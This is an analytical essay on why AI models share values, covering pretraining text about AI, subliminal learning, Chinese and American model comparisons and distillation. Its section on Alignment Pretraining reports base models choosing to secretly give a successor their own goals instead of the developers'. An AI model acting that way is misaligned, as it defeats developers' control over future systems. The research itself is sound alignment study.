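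On personality questionnaires, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight traits, and GLM matched Claude almost as well. This suggests that models may share a general idea of a well-behaved assistant that isn't tied to any one company's product. They could learn this idea from assistant-written text, from descriptions of how an AI ought to behave, or from post-training that aims for the same conduct at every company.

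### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide the most direct evidence that text about AI in a pretraining corpus changes how a model behaves. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus several million invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

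The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two options. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The first results column covers situations that the invented documents had also described, and the second covers situations they had not.

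| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Much of the difference survived post-training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included about 150,000 safety examples, and the same preference optimisation. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary web text. The documents also reduced misaligned choices when the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of base model training.

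The documents about bad behaviour had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned options less often than the one trained on ordinary text, so a model doesn't necessarily keep the behaviour its pretraining text describes. Perhaps post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it clearly.

These documents describe how AIs behave, whereas most assistant-written pages on the web are about ordinary subjects such as recipes and software. Language models wrote both sets of these documents, but the two sets moved the base models in opposite directions, so what they described about AI mattered, not just that an AI had written them. The gain from removing ordinary discussion of AI also suggests that human writing about AI can influence models even without assistant-written text.

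The study has other limits. Tice and colleagues trained only one small model of each kind. The questions offered two options, and the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned other risks, such as dangerous requests from users. Developers of leading models use much longer post-training, which might erase more of the effect. The study also measured how an AI behaves towards its developers, so its results do little to explain why models agree on politics or on how to rank outcomes.

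### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Assistant-written text could also pass on preferences that nobody can see in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained only on these numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too.

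At first, this seemed to work only if the teacher and student had started from the same model. A simplified version of the mathematical argument shows why a shared start helps. Suppose that the teacher acquires its preference through a small change $d$ to its weights. This changes its outputs by approximately $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its own weights then change by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, and the overlap between the two changes is

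$$d \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J d\right) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, even if the outputs it imitates are only numbers. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs respond to its weights differently, so $J$ no longer matches and the guarantee fails.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a single vector to its internal state, and that a student trained on that model's numbers learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed over half of its new preference for the animal. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, so Blank and colleagues argued that one model's numbers wouldn't carry the preference to a different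 model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concluded that the two models must start from the same weights for the preference to transfer.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo showed that this isn't so. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and varied whether the teacher and student shared starting weights, data order, corpus, size and design. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain when it did.

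| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and corpora | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain the transfer between different models. Pairs of one Pythia and one OLMo model produced 774 runs above every control, while shuffled data produced more than 229 such runs only 5 per cent of the time. But the effect was usually much weaker than between copies of one model, and the strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at predicting text in general.

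Part of the explanation may be how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that kept these frequencies but not the order of the numbers. Between copies of the same model, the sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Any student can pick up a preference for certain numbers, whatever its starting weights, so this kind of signal could cross between models more easily than one that depends on matching internal vectors.

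Other studies from late 2026 also found that the effect is limited. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found weak transfer between different base models and concluded that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share one. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of a skill, counting letters in words. A student with the same base model as its teacher gained 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student with a different base model reached only 9.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control, although direct training on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9 per cent.

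Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. In Tang and colleagues' larger set of tests, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A developer can train this way using its own models or downloaded ones, but web text contains only the words an assistant chose, so the weaker results in the table are a better guide to what it could pass on. Those results concern favourite animals, trees and colours, and nobody has shown that moral or political values spread between unrelated models through web text in this way.

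### Whether assistant text makes values similar

There is strong evidence that base models learn an assistant's style and name from assistant-written text. Text about AI also seems likely to affect how models behave when they act as an AI. Both effects should be similar across companies because many pretraining corpora include the same web pages. There is much less evidence that assistant-written text explains why models agree on broader questions, such as which policies are better.

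Political opinions are hard to explain this way. One of the three left-leaning corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied, Pythia's, was complete two years before ChatGPT appeared, so its leaning can't have come from assistant-written text. People who write online could have produced the leaning in all three.

Timing causes a similar problem for older findings, such as the near-unanimous choice of Biden by the models that Potter and colleagues tested in 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that assistants had written or edited only about 7 per cent of pages on .com sites by February and March of that year, and most of the models had learned from earlier versions of the web. A small amount of text could still have mattered if the models drew on it mainly when acting as assistants. But several had also learned from assistants' answers during post-training, which is a more direct influence.

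Assistant-written text may affect the values of newer models more, because their training data contains more of it. If so, base models with later training data should have more similar values, just as they increasingly give themselves similar names. That trend alone wouldn't prove that assistant text was the cause, because developers of newer models also share more methods and other data.

To settle whether assistant-written text makes models' values more similar, researchers would have to train base models with and without it and compare their values. They could collect two bodies of human writing from before 2022, using different sources for each, and train two models on each body. For one model in each pair, they would replace some of the human text with assistant-written text on the same subjects. If assistant text causes similarity, the two models trained on it should agree more than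 the two trained without it. The researchers should make this comparison both before and after post-training the models in different ways, since a difference that disappears during post-training couldn't explain why finished assistants agree.

Existing projects have done only parts of this experiment. The corpora that Levine and colleagues used for talkie and its modern twin differ in far more than the presence of assistants. Tice and colleagues changed what their corpus said about AI, but didn't compare models built from different corpora. Each of their models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, so four models of that size would need about 80,000 hours, which a well-funded research group could manage.

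## Chinese and Western models compared

If models agree because their developers used the same texts and training practices, models from countries with different languages, laws and publics should agree less. Chinese and American companies build most of the leading models, so researchers can treat the two groups as a natural experiment, in which similar groups face different conditions without anyone arranging it.

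In London in 1854, two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets. One drew from a sewage-filled stretch of the Thames, the other from further upstream. The physician John Snow found far more cholera deaths among the first company's customers. His comparison worked because the households were otherwise similar and the water was different. If a pipe had joined the two supplies, similar death rates wouldn't have shown that the water was harmless.

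Chinese and American developers work partly in different languages, answer to different governments and serve different publics. Those publics disagree on some moral questions, so researchers can check whether the models agree with each other and which public they resemble. How much the comparison shows depends largely on whether the two groups of models share training sources.

### What Chinese rules require

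Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023) describes the draft rules of April 2023, which would have required AI-generated content to "embody" core socialist values and barred it from calling for the overthrow of the socialist system, inciting separatism or promoting terrorism. The final measures, in force since August 2023, instead require anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold" those values. The official list of twelve values includes patriotism and harmony as well as freedom, equality and justice, so it doesn't settle questions such as whether a model should approve of divorce.

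The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) gives developers more specific instructions. It tells companies to sample each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, and to reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. They must also filter the data they keep, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's output must be free of 31 listed risks. An earlier standard listed similar risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both standards, some of the risks are widely recognised, such as disclosing personal information, while others concern how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

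The 2025 standard allows foreign training data as long as companies combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. A company could therefore follow these rules and still train largely on English text. The law pushes Chinese models away from American ones on politics, but it regulates most areas of private morality much less.

### Twenty models and two publics

For *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Ernie, and ten American ones, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. One was a 36-item questionnaire on six moral foundations, with statements such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey, about how far actions such as divorce, euthanasia and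 terrorism can be justified. Each model took each survey 20 times under each set of instructions, and the researchers averaged its answers.

They compared these averages with the answers of individual people. The moral foundations comparison used 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and the World Values Survey comparison used 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants. They rescaled each person's and each model's ratings to average zero, so that a habit of giving high ratings wouldn't affect the result, then measured similarity as the correlation between a person's answers and a model's.

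A regression then estimated how this similarity $s$ depends on the person's nationality $N$ and the model's origin $M$:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_N N + \beta_M M + \beta_{NM}\,NM$$

Both $N$ and $M$ are 0.5 for China and −0.5 for the United States. On the World Values Survey questions, $\beta_N$ was −0.30, so models' answers correlated 0.30 less with those of Chinese people than with those of Americans, averaged over the two groups of models. The interaction $\beta_{NM}$ was 0.03, so this gap was about a tenth smaller for Chinese models ($0.30 - 0.03/2 = 0.285$) than for American ones ($0.30 + 0.03/2 = 0.315$).

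On the moral foundations survey, the gap was about 0.18, and the model's country made no detectable difference. This survey is a weaker test than the World Values Survey, because the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, it was closer to Chinese people. Perhaps Americans' answers on moral foundations are more alike, which would put them closer to any average. That can't explain the whole result, since all 20 models tilted towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

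Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Ernie 4.5, always refused to answer some World Values Survey questions, such as those about abortion. The main result for that survey therefore comes from eight Chinese and seven American models.

No single question accounts for the gap. Models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese people did, and corporal punishment and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to less justifiable. Removing any one of these questions narrowed the gap by a tenth at most. Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones, even though the Chinese public is less accepting than the American public. Among the moral foundations, only care helped explain the gap, which narrowed by about a third when care was removed. Americans and models rated care above every other concern, while Chinese people gave it average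 ratings.

Because the study includes only two publics, "American" may be too specific a label. The models might just as closely resemble Canadians, Germans, or the young and educated people who write much of the Chinese internet.

### Asking in Chinese

The gap of 0.30 already allows for language, because Haslett and colleagues compared Chinese people's answers with answers the models gave in Chinese. They also varied the language and told some models that they were Chinese or American. On the World Values Survey, a model's similarity to people rose by 0.042 when the language matched the people's nationality and by 0.038 when the assigned nationality matched it.

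Haslett and colleagues consider these effects slight, but they matter a little more than they appear to, because switching from English to Chinese makes a model both more like Chinese people and less like Americans. The switch therefore narrows the gap between the two similarities by about twice 0.042, or 0.08. Switching the assigned nationality narrows it by about another 0.08. Even so, the models remained closer to Americans.

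A study of one American model found the same limit across many more languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini similar questions in the languages of the countries covered by the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model's answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers about cheating on taxes and taking bribes were almost equally disapproving in every language. Its answers about homosexuality, abortion and divorce clustered around those typical of Western countries. Its answers about political violence, however, varied more between countries than people's own answers did.

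### Where the models divide

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the conclusion of Haslett and colleagues. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This method avoids asking models directly for their opinions, since direct questions often produce unstable answers.

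American models writing in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both the language and the developer, but the researchers also found differences between models from different regions when they averaged over languages.

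Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model leaned towards centralised planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

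The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Haslett and colleagues compared whole patterns of answers, so agreement on most questions could outweigh disagreement on a few. In their regional profiles, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average rating of each political theme, which removes what all the models have in common. Their list of contested people contains only the 40 largest differences among nearly 4,000. Their results therefore show what models disagree about but don't measure how much they disagree overall.

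Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, found both agreement and disagreement between Chinese and Western models in one set of tests, though much of their analysis reprints earlier studies of models from 2024 or before. In dilemmas between two good options, Chinese and Western models had the same order of priorities. Overall, the models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, the long term over the short term 84 per cent and the community over the individual 72 per cent. One would not expect models that had simply absorbed American individualism to favour the community, but without answers from people for comparison, it is hard to say which public's views this preference resembles.

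Other dilemmas grew more severe over five steps. As they did, models remained consistent about care but diverged on authority. Liu and colleagues describe authority as increasingly specific to each model, so the split wasn't clearly between countries.

| Topic | Chinese and Western models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, divorce and corporal punishment | Mostly agree, closer to Americans | Haslett and colleagues |
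| Care for others | Agree | Haslett and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Truth or loyalty | Agree | Liu and colleagues |
| Authority in severe dilemmas | Divide, but not clearly by country | Liu and colleagues |
| Dissidents and communist leaders | Divide by country | Buyl and colleagues |

The Qwen model that took Claude's name but kept Beijing's position on Taiwan also belongs in the last group. Models from the two countries seem to differ mainly where Chinese rules give developers a reason to train a particular position. Elsewhere, developers may leave in place whatever values their data and methods produce. But the studies differed in method as well as topic. The models agreed when they rated actions or chose between options, and differed when they described people in their own words. Nobody has tested both kinds of topic with both methods.

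### Why the agreement doesn't look universal

On questions where Americans and Chinese people disagree, both Chinese and Western models are closer to Americans. If the models had learned only the values that all societies share, they should be about equally close to both publics. The result is evidence against the idea that models inherit their values from human universals, at least on these questions.

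A defender of shared structure could reply that any large, varied body of writing leads a capable learner to oppose corporal punishment and accept divorce, and that Americans happen to be closer to those views. This would be hard to dismiss if Chinese and Western models had learned from separate sources, but they probably didn't. Haslett and colleagues point out that about half of the web is in English. They also note that companies everywhere train models to be harmless, which may explain the high ratings for care. Developers also use the same public datasets.

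*The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models generally had more knowledge of Chinese history, literature and poetry than American models. The differences in how Chinese developers trained their models were therefore enough to change the models' knowledge, but most of their measured moral answers were still close to those of American models.

### Distillation between the two countries

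Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, would be the most direct link between Chinese and Western models. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies' report, calls this the core of the companies' strategy. It says that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

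The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their developers didn't release them until August and September 2025. It describes the transfer of skills such as programming, mathematics and customer service, not values. Solutions to mathematics problems probably carry few opinions, but the advisory also mentions writing and "coach/assistant capabilities", which could carry more.

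China rejected the accusation. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the charge groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

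Chinese documents confirm that the practice is common, though its scale is unclear. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records for a report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Such translation could help explain why asking a model questions in Chinese changes its answers so little, since some of its Chinese training text may have come from an American model.

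In the same report, an American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These claims are about capability, so they don't settle how much distillation affects values. A small set of example answers could change a model's opinions without making it much more capable.

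*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. Researchers making future comparisons will therefore have to check what American models were built on, as well as Chinese ones.

### Attempts to measure distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to detect distillation from models' outputs. One method uses manipulative prompts to make a model contradict the facts about who built it. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. In the other method, a model rates from 1 to 5 how closely replies resemble GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.72 for Doubao and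 3.63 for Llama 3.1. A different version of GPT-4o scored 4.24.

The identity test has several problems. Prompts can lead a model to give another model's name. DeepSeek-V3 falsely identified itself as another known model in 25 per cent of attempts, but the rate fell to 7 per cent when Lee and colleagues excluded prompts containing identity-related words and counted only replies that contained such words. Names can also come from web text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 29 per cent, higher than any Qwen base model tested. Developers can easily hide the evidence too. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT's output, but Phi-4's replies mostly named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. Post-training cut the rate of Qwen 2.5's largest open model from 21 per cent to zero.

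Comparing replies also gives ambiguous evidence, and like the previous method, it doesn't measure values. When Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, its similarity score rose with each pass through the data, so distillation raises the score. But two companies that want the same clear, polite answers could also get a high score without copying each other.

### What the comparison can still show

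A simple calculation shows why contamination makes the agreement so hard to interpret. Suppose that sources shared with American models determine a share $q$ of a Chinese model's tilt towards Americans, and that separate Chinese sources determine the rest. If the shared sources alone would produce the American models' gap of 0.315, and the Chinese sources alone a gap of $x$, then

$$0.285 = 0.315\,q + (1-q)\,x$$

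If $q$ is 0.5, $x$ is 0.255, so a model built only from Chinese sources would lean towards Americans nearly as much as today's models do, which would favour shared structure. If $q$ is 0.9, $x$ is only 0.015, so such a model would hardly lean either way, which would favour shared bias. Nobody knows $q$, so the measured gaps are consistent with both explanations.

Differences between the models are easier to interpret than agreement. Shared sources make models more alike, so when Chinese and American models still differ on dissidents, something about their developers, languages or laws must outweigh that effect.

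Researchers can also compare Chinese models that had different amounts of exposure to American ones. Baichuan 2, Yi-34B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, three of the models in Haslett and colleagues' study, came out before the campaigns that the American agencies describe, yet they also leaned towards Americans. So those campaigns can't be the only cause, though these models could have learned the preference from English web text or from ChatGPT's answers in public datasets. Doubao would also be useful to test because it showed few signs of distillation, but the study didn't include it.

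Liu and colleagues report that the assistant version of Llama 3 8B leaned towards American survey answers, while a version with more training on Chinese text leaned towards Chinese ones. This suggests that the training text matters more than the original developer's country. However, the models were simulating survey participants from each country, so the result may reflect what they had learned about Chinese opinion rather than how they would answer without that role.

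An uncontaminated comparison would need a Chinese model trained only on text written in Chinese before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, excluding translations from English. People in China would need to write its example answers and judge its replies without using any existing assistant or American guidelines on what counts as harmless. An American model of the same size and design would need equally separate sources. Researchers would also need to compare both models with people from many countries, since a model that leans towards Americans might be even closer to people from another country.

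Even that Chinese corpus wouldn't be a neutral sample of Chinese opinion, because censorship affects what people publish and what stays online. If the resulting model differed from the American one, researchers would still have to find out whether it had learned what Chinese people value or what they were allowed to write.

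## Predictions that separate the explanations

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it. An observation with a ratio near 1 therefore barely changes the odds between the explanations, however striking it looks.

Some invented figures illustrate why agreement is stronger evidence for shared structure when models have separate training data. Suppose models with much the same data agree about a value, and the probability of this was 0.9 under shared structure and 0.85 under shared bias. The ratio is 1.06, which would raise the probability of shared structure from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose models with separate data agree, and the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 4, which would raise it from 50 to 80 per cent,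 whereas disagreement would have lowered it to 20 per cent. It would take about 24 independent agreements between models with common data to match one agreement between models with separate data, and models with common data don't give independent evidence.

The two accounts make different predictions about at least seven kinds of evidence:

| Test | If shared structure is right | If shared bias is right | Run so far? |
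|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on separate corpora | Values agree | Values agree only by luck | In part |
| Models trained only on text from before chatbots, or from an earlier century | Values resemble those of today's models | Values follow the texts of the period | In part |
| Rising capability, with data overlap held fixed | Models from separate corpora grow more alike | Only models with common sources do | Only with overlap uncontrolled |
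| Base models compared with finished assistants | Base models already agree | Base models agree only if their corpora overlap | Yes, on overlapping corpora |
| Arbitrary preferences | Models agree less where people agree less | Models agree even on arbitrary choices | Yes, for single words |
| Long reasoning, rewording and strong optimisation | Agreement survives | Agreement often breaks | In part |
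| Training largely by reinforcement on tasks | Values learned from human text persist | Values follow the tasks and rewards | Indirect evidence |

### Separate corpora and historical text

Chinese and American models share too many sources to provide the first test. Models trained on old text come closer. The best comparison of values comes from the study by Yakura and colleagues in which people guessed the moral judgments of talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931. To set up the study, the researchers collected verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5 on 12 topics, including contraception, abortion, the death penalty and women in high political office. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of them. If the verdicts had been chosen at random, the models would have disagreed on ten or more topics only about 2 per cent of the time.

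This counts against the idea that all rich human text leads to the same views on contested questions, but it provides little evidence about less contested values. The researchers deliberately chose contested topics, taking four of them from a list of survey questions on which American opinion had moved furthest. Talkie could disagree with GPT-5.5 about all 12 topics and still rank saving a life above receiving a kayak.

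Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. That is a prediction, and talkie might have given a different verdict if the question had stipulated that the couple would be happy. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers made it choose one. The paper describes talkie in one place as having no instruction tuning and in another as instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether Claude's part in talkie's post-training could have affected the verdicts.

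Other evidence suggests that a model's values depend on when its training text was written. When researchers fine-tuned models on novels from each decade, the share of responses portraying women as leaders rose from 8 per cent for the 1950s to 22 per cent for the 2010s. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. When a prompt mentioned "the Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced the period's hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and another wrote a demographic analysis with invented figures. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. These are single samples from models that continue whatever text they are given, so they show that the models learned the prejudice but not whether they would favour it when given a choice.

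Defenders of shared structure can reply that old print isn't a rich enough sample of humanity. Yakura and colleagues point out that literate and well-connected people wrote most of what survives. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of old texts may not model the minds of their writers. The web is a biased sample too, so the reply works only if they can state a standard of richness that the web meets and talkie's corpus doesn't.

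A better version of the test is already possible with talkie's modern twin, which was trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers could test both base models on Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes, leaving out any that a reader in 1930 wouldn't understand. Both models are already trained, so the main expense would be running them.

The result would still need a correction for noise, because talkie is the weaker of the twins and a weaker model gives noisier answers, which would make the two look less alike than they are. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on machine-transcribed old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

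Post-training is harder to keep separate. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, came closer than talkie's developers did. Their model, TypewriterLM, learned from 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913. Every word in the example answers for its post-training had to come from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the instructions for 1,000 of these examples and another model helped select the answers, so some modern influence remains. Agreement between TypewriterLM and talkie wouldn't be strong evidence for shared structure, since both learned from old English books, probably many of the same ones.

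A pair of models trained in different languages would be more informative. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. That model and an English one with the same cutoff would have learned from almost entirely different books. If both ranked a duty to a parent above a duty to a stranger by a similar margin, shared texts would be an unlikely explanation.

Training a new pair wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens so, going by Tice and colleagues' models, another model like talkie should take about 18,000 chip-hours on the same hardware. Finding enough text would be harder. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but smaller literatures may never yield that much.

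Text from just before chatbots is plentiful, but it supports a narrower test. If a model trained only on that text shows a value, chatbots can't be the source, but the habits of people who write online still could be. The same limit applies to Pythia's left-leaning corpus.

### Capability with the data held fixed

Mazeika and colleagues' finding that utilities converge as models improve would be much stronger evidence if the amount of shared data had stayed constant. Newer studies don't hold it constant either. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models would highlight in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picked 14. Two readers had 4.1 picks in common and two models had 8.7, while chance would give 2.8. Corrected for sentence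 position and length, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The newer models had probably also seen more of the same text, including text by other models.

The trend isn't universal either. Kirgis found that models' moral foundations differed more as capability rose. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree". Answers became more conventional with each release in four of six major model families, but Claude's most recent generation partly reversed this shift. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

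Levine and colleagues have trained several pairs of old-text and web-text models, each pair larger than the last, which is almost the design this test needs. Researchers could measure how similar the two models in each pair are and, after correcting for noise, see whether similarity rises with size while the overlap in training data stays close to zero. If similarity rose only among the web models, that would support shared bias. Defenders of shared structure could still say that the models were too small, since the largest pair has 13 billion parameters. For the test to be fair, they should state in advance the size at which they expect values to converge.

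### Base models and finished assistants

If base models agree before they are trained as assistants, post-training can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have tested this several times and found that base models do have views to compare. Alizadeh and colleagues elicited coherent moral labels from four base models, and three base models from different developers had similar politics.

Base models are hard to question because they often don't answer. Parikh got around this by comparing the probabilities that each base model gave to about six popular answers per category. The answer that was most common among the 105 models already had the highest probability in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. The same method would work for moral choices, and open base models make it easy to apply.

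Agreement between base models is nearly as likely under shared bias as under shared structure, if the bias comes from the common web corpus. Such agreement can count against post-training as the source of a value, but it can't show whether the value comes from human writing in general or from the part that developers collected. Disagreement would be more informative, but only if the models ranked values in a different order. Shared structure is compatible with differences of degree, such as the one between Llama and Gemma over "freedom" and "love".

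### Arbitrary preferences

Shared structure would explain the pattern well if models agreed only on preferences that most people everywhere may have reasons to hold, such as preferring health to illness. But Parikh's results show that models also agree where nobody has a reason to favour one answer, such as which tree to name first. Oak made up 95 per cent of the models' answers, compared with 31 per cent of first answers in an older study of American students. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories Parikh could compare.

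Human habits could still be the source if each model always gives the most common human answer, but this fits oak and not the overall pattern. When Parikh gave each model one vote, models and people had the same favourite in only 5 of 14 categories. Models also don't choose the most frequent word. If they had drawn their answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in large collections of text, the favourite would have averaged 12 per cent of answers, not 63.

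One of these preferences may come from a particular dataset. When asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The base version of OLMo 3.1 never chose it in 199 valid answers, but after supervised fine-tuning the model chose it 14 per cent of the time. In the fine-tuning data, a made-up tool for generating random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh found only a correlation, and OLMo's preference fell to 2 per cent after reinforcement learning, so the dataset can't fully explain what other companies' models do. Training copies of the model with and without those examples would show whether they cause the preference.

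Similar wording doesn't show that models have similar values, but some of their agreement on moral questions has a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) found that most models gave the common-sense answer to clear questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. On ambiguous questions, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models were uncertain, but a few large proprietary models shared clear preferences. Human agreement can explain the shared answers to clear questions better than the shared preferences on ambiguous ones.

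The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* could extend the test. It makes models choose between pairs of well-known people, companies and countries, and according to Parikh, the models' rankings are almost identical. Researchers would have to ask people in many countries to make the same choices, because some shared preferences, such as a dislike of a notorious dictator, aren't arbitrary.

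### Reasoning, rewording and strong optimisation

If agreement reflects something deep in human data, it should survive changes to the question. Agreement on simple choices often does. For example, models still named oak first in 95 per cent of answers when they weren't told to reply in one word. But diamond rose from 30 to 88 per cent of answers when the request changed from "a gemstone" to "a precious stone", although the second figure comes from a smaller group of models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that moral language in a dilemma also shifts models' verdicts, and in different ways in different languages. Exchange rates between lives are too unstable to use in this test.

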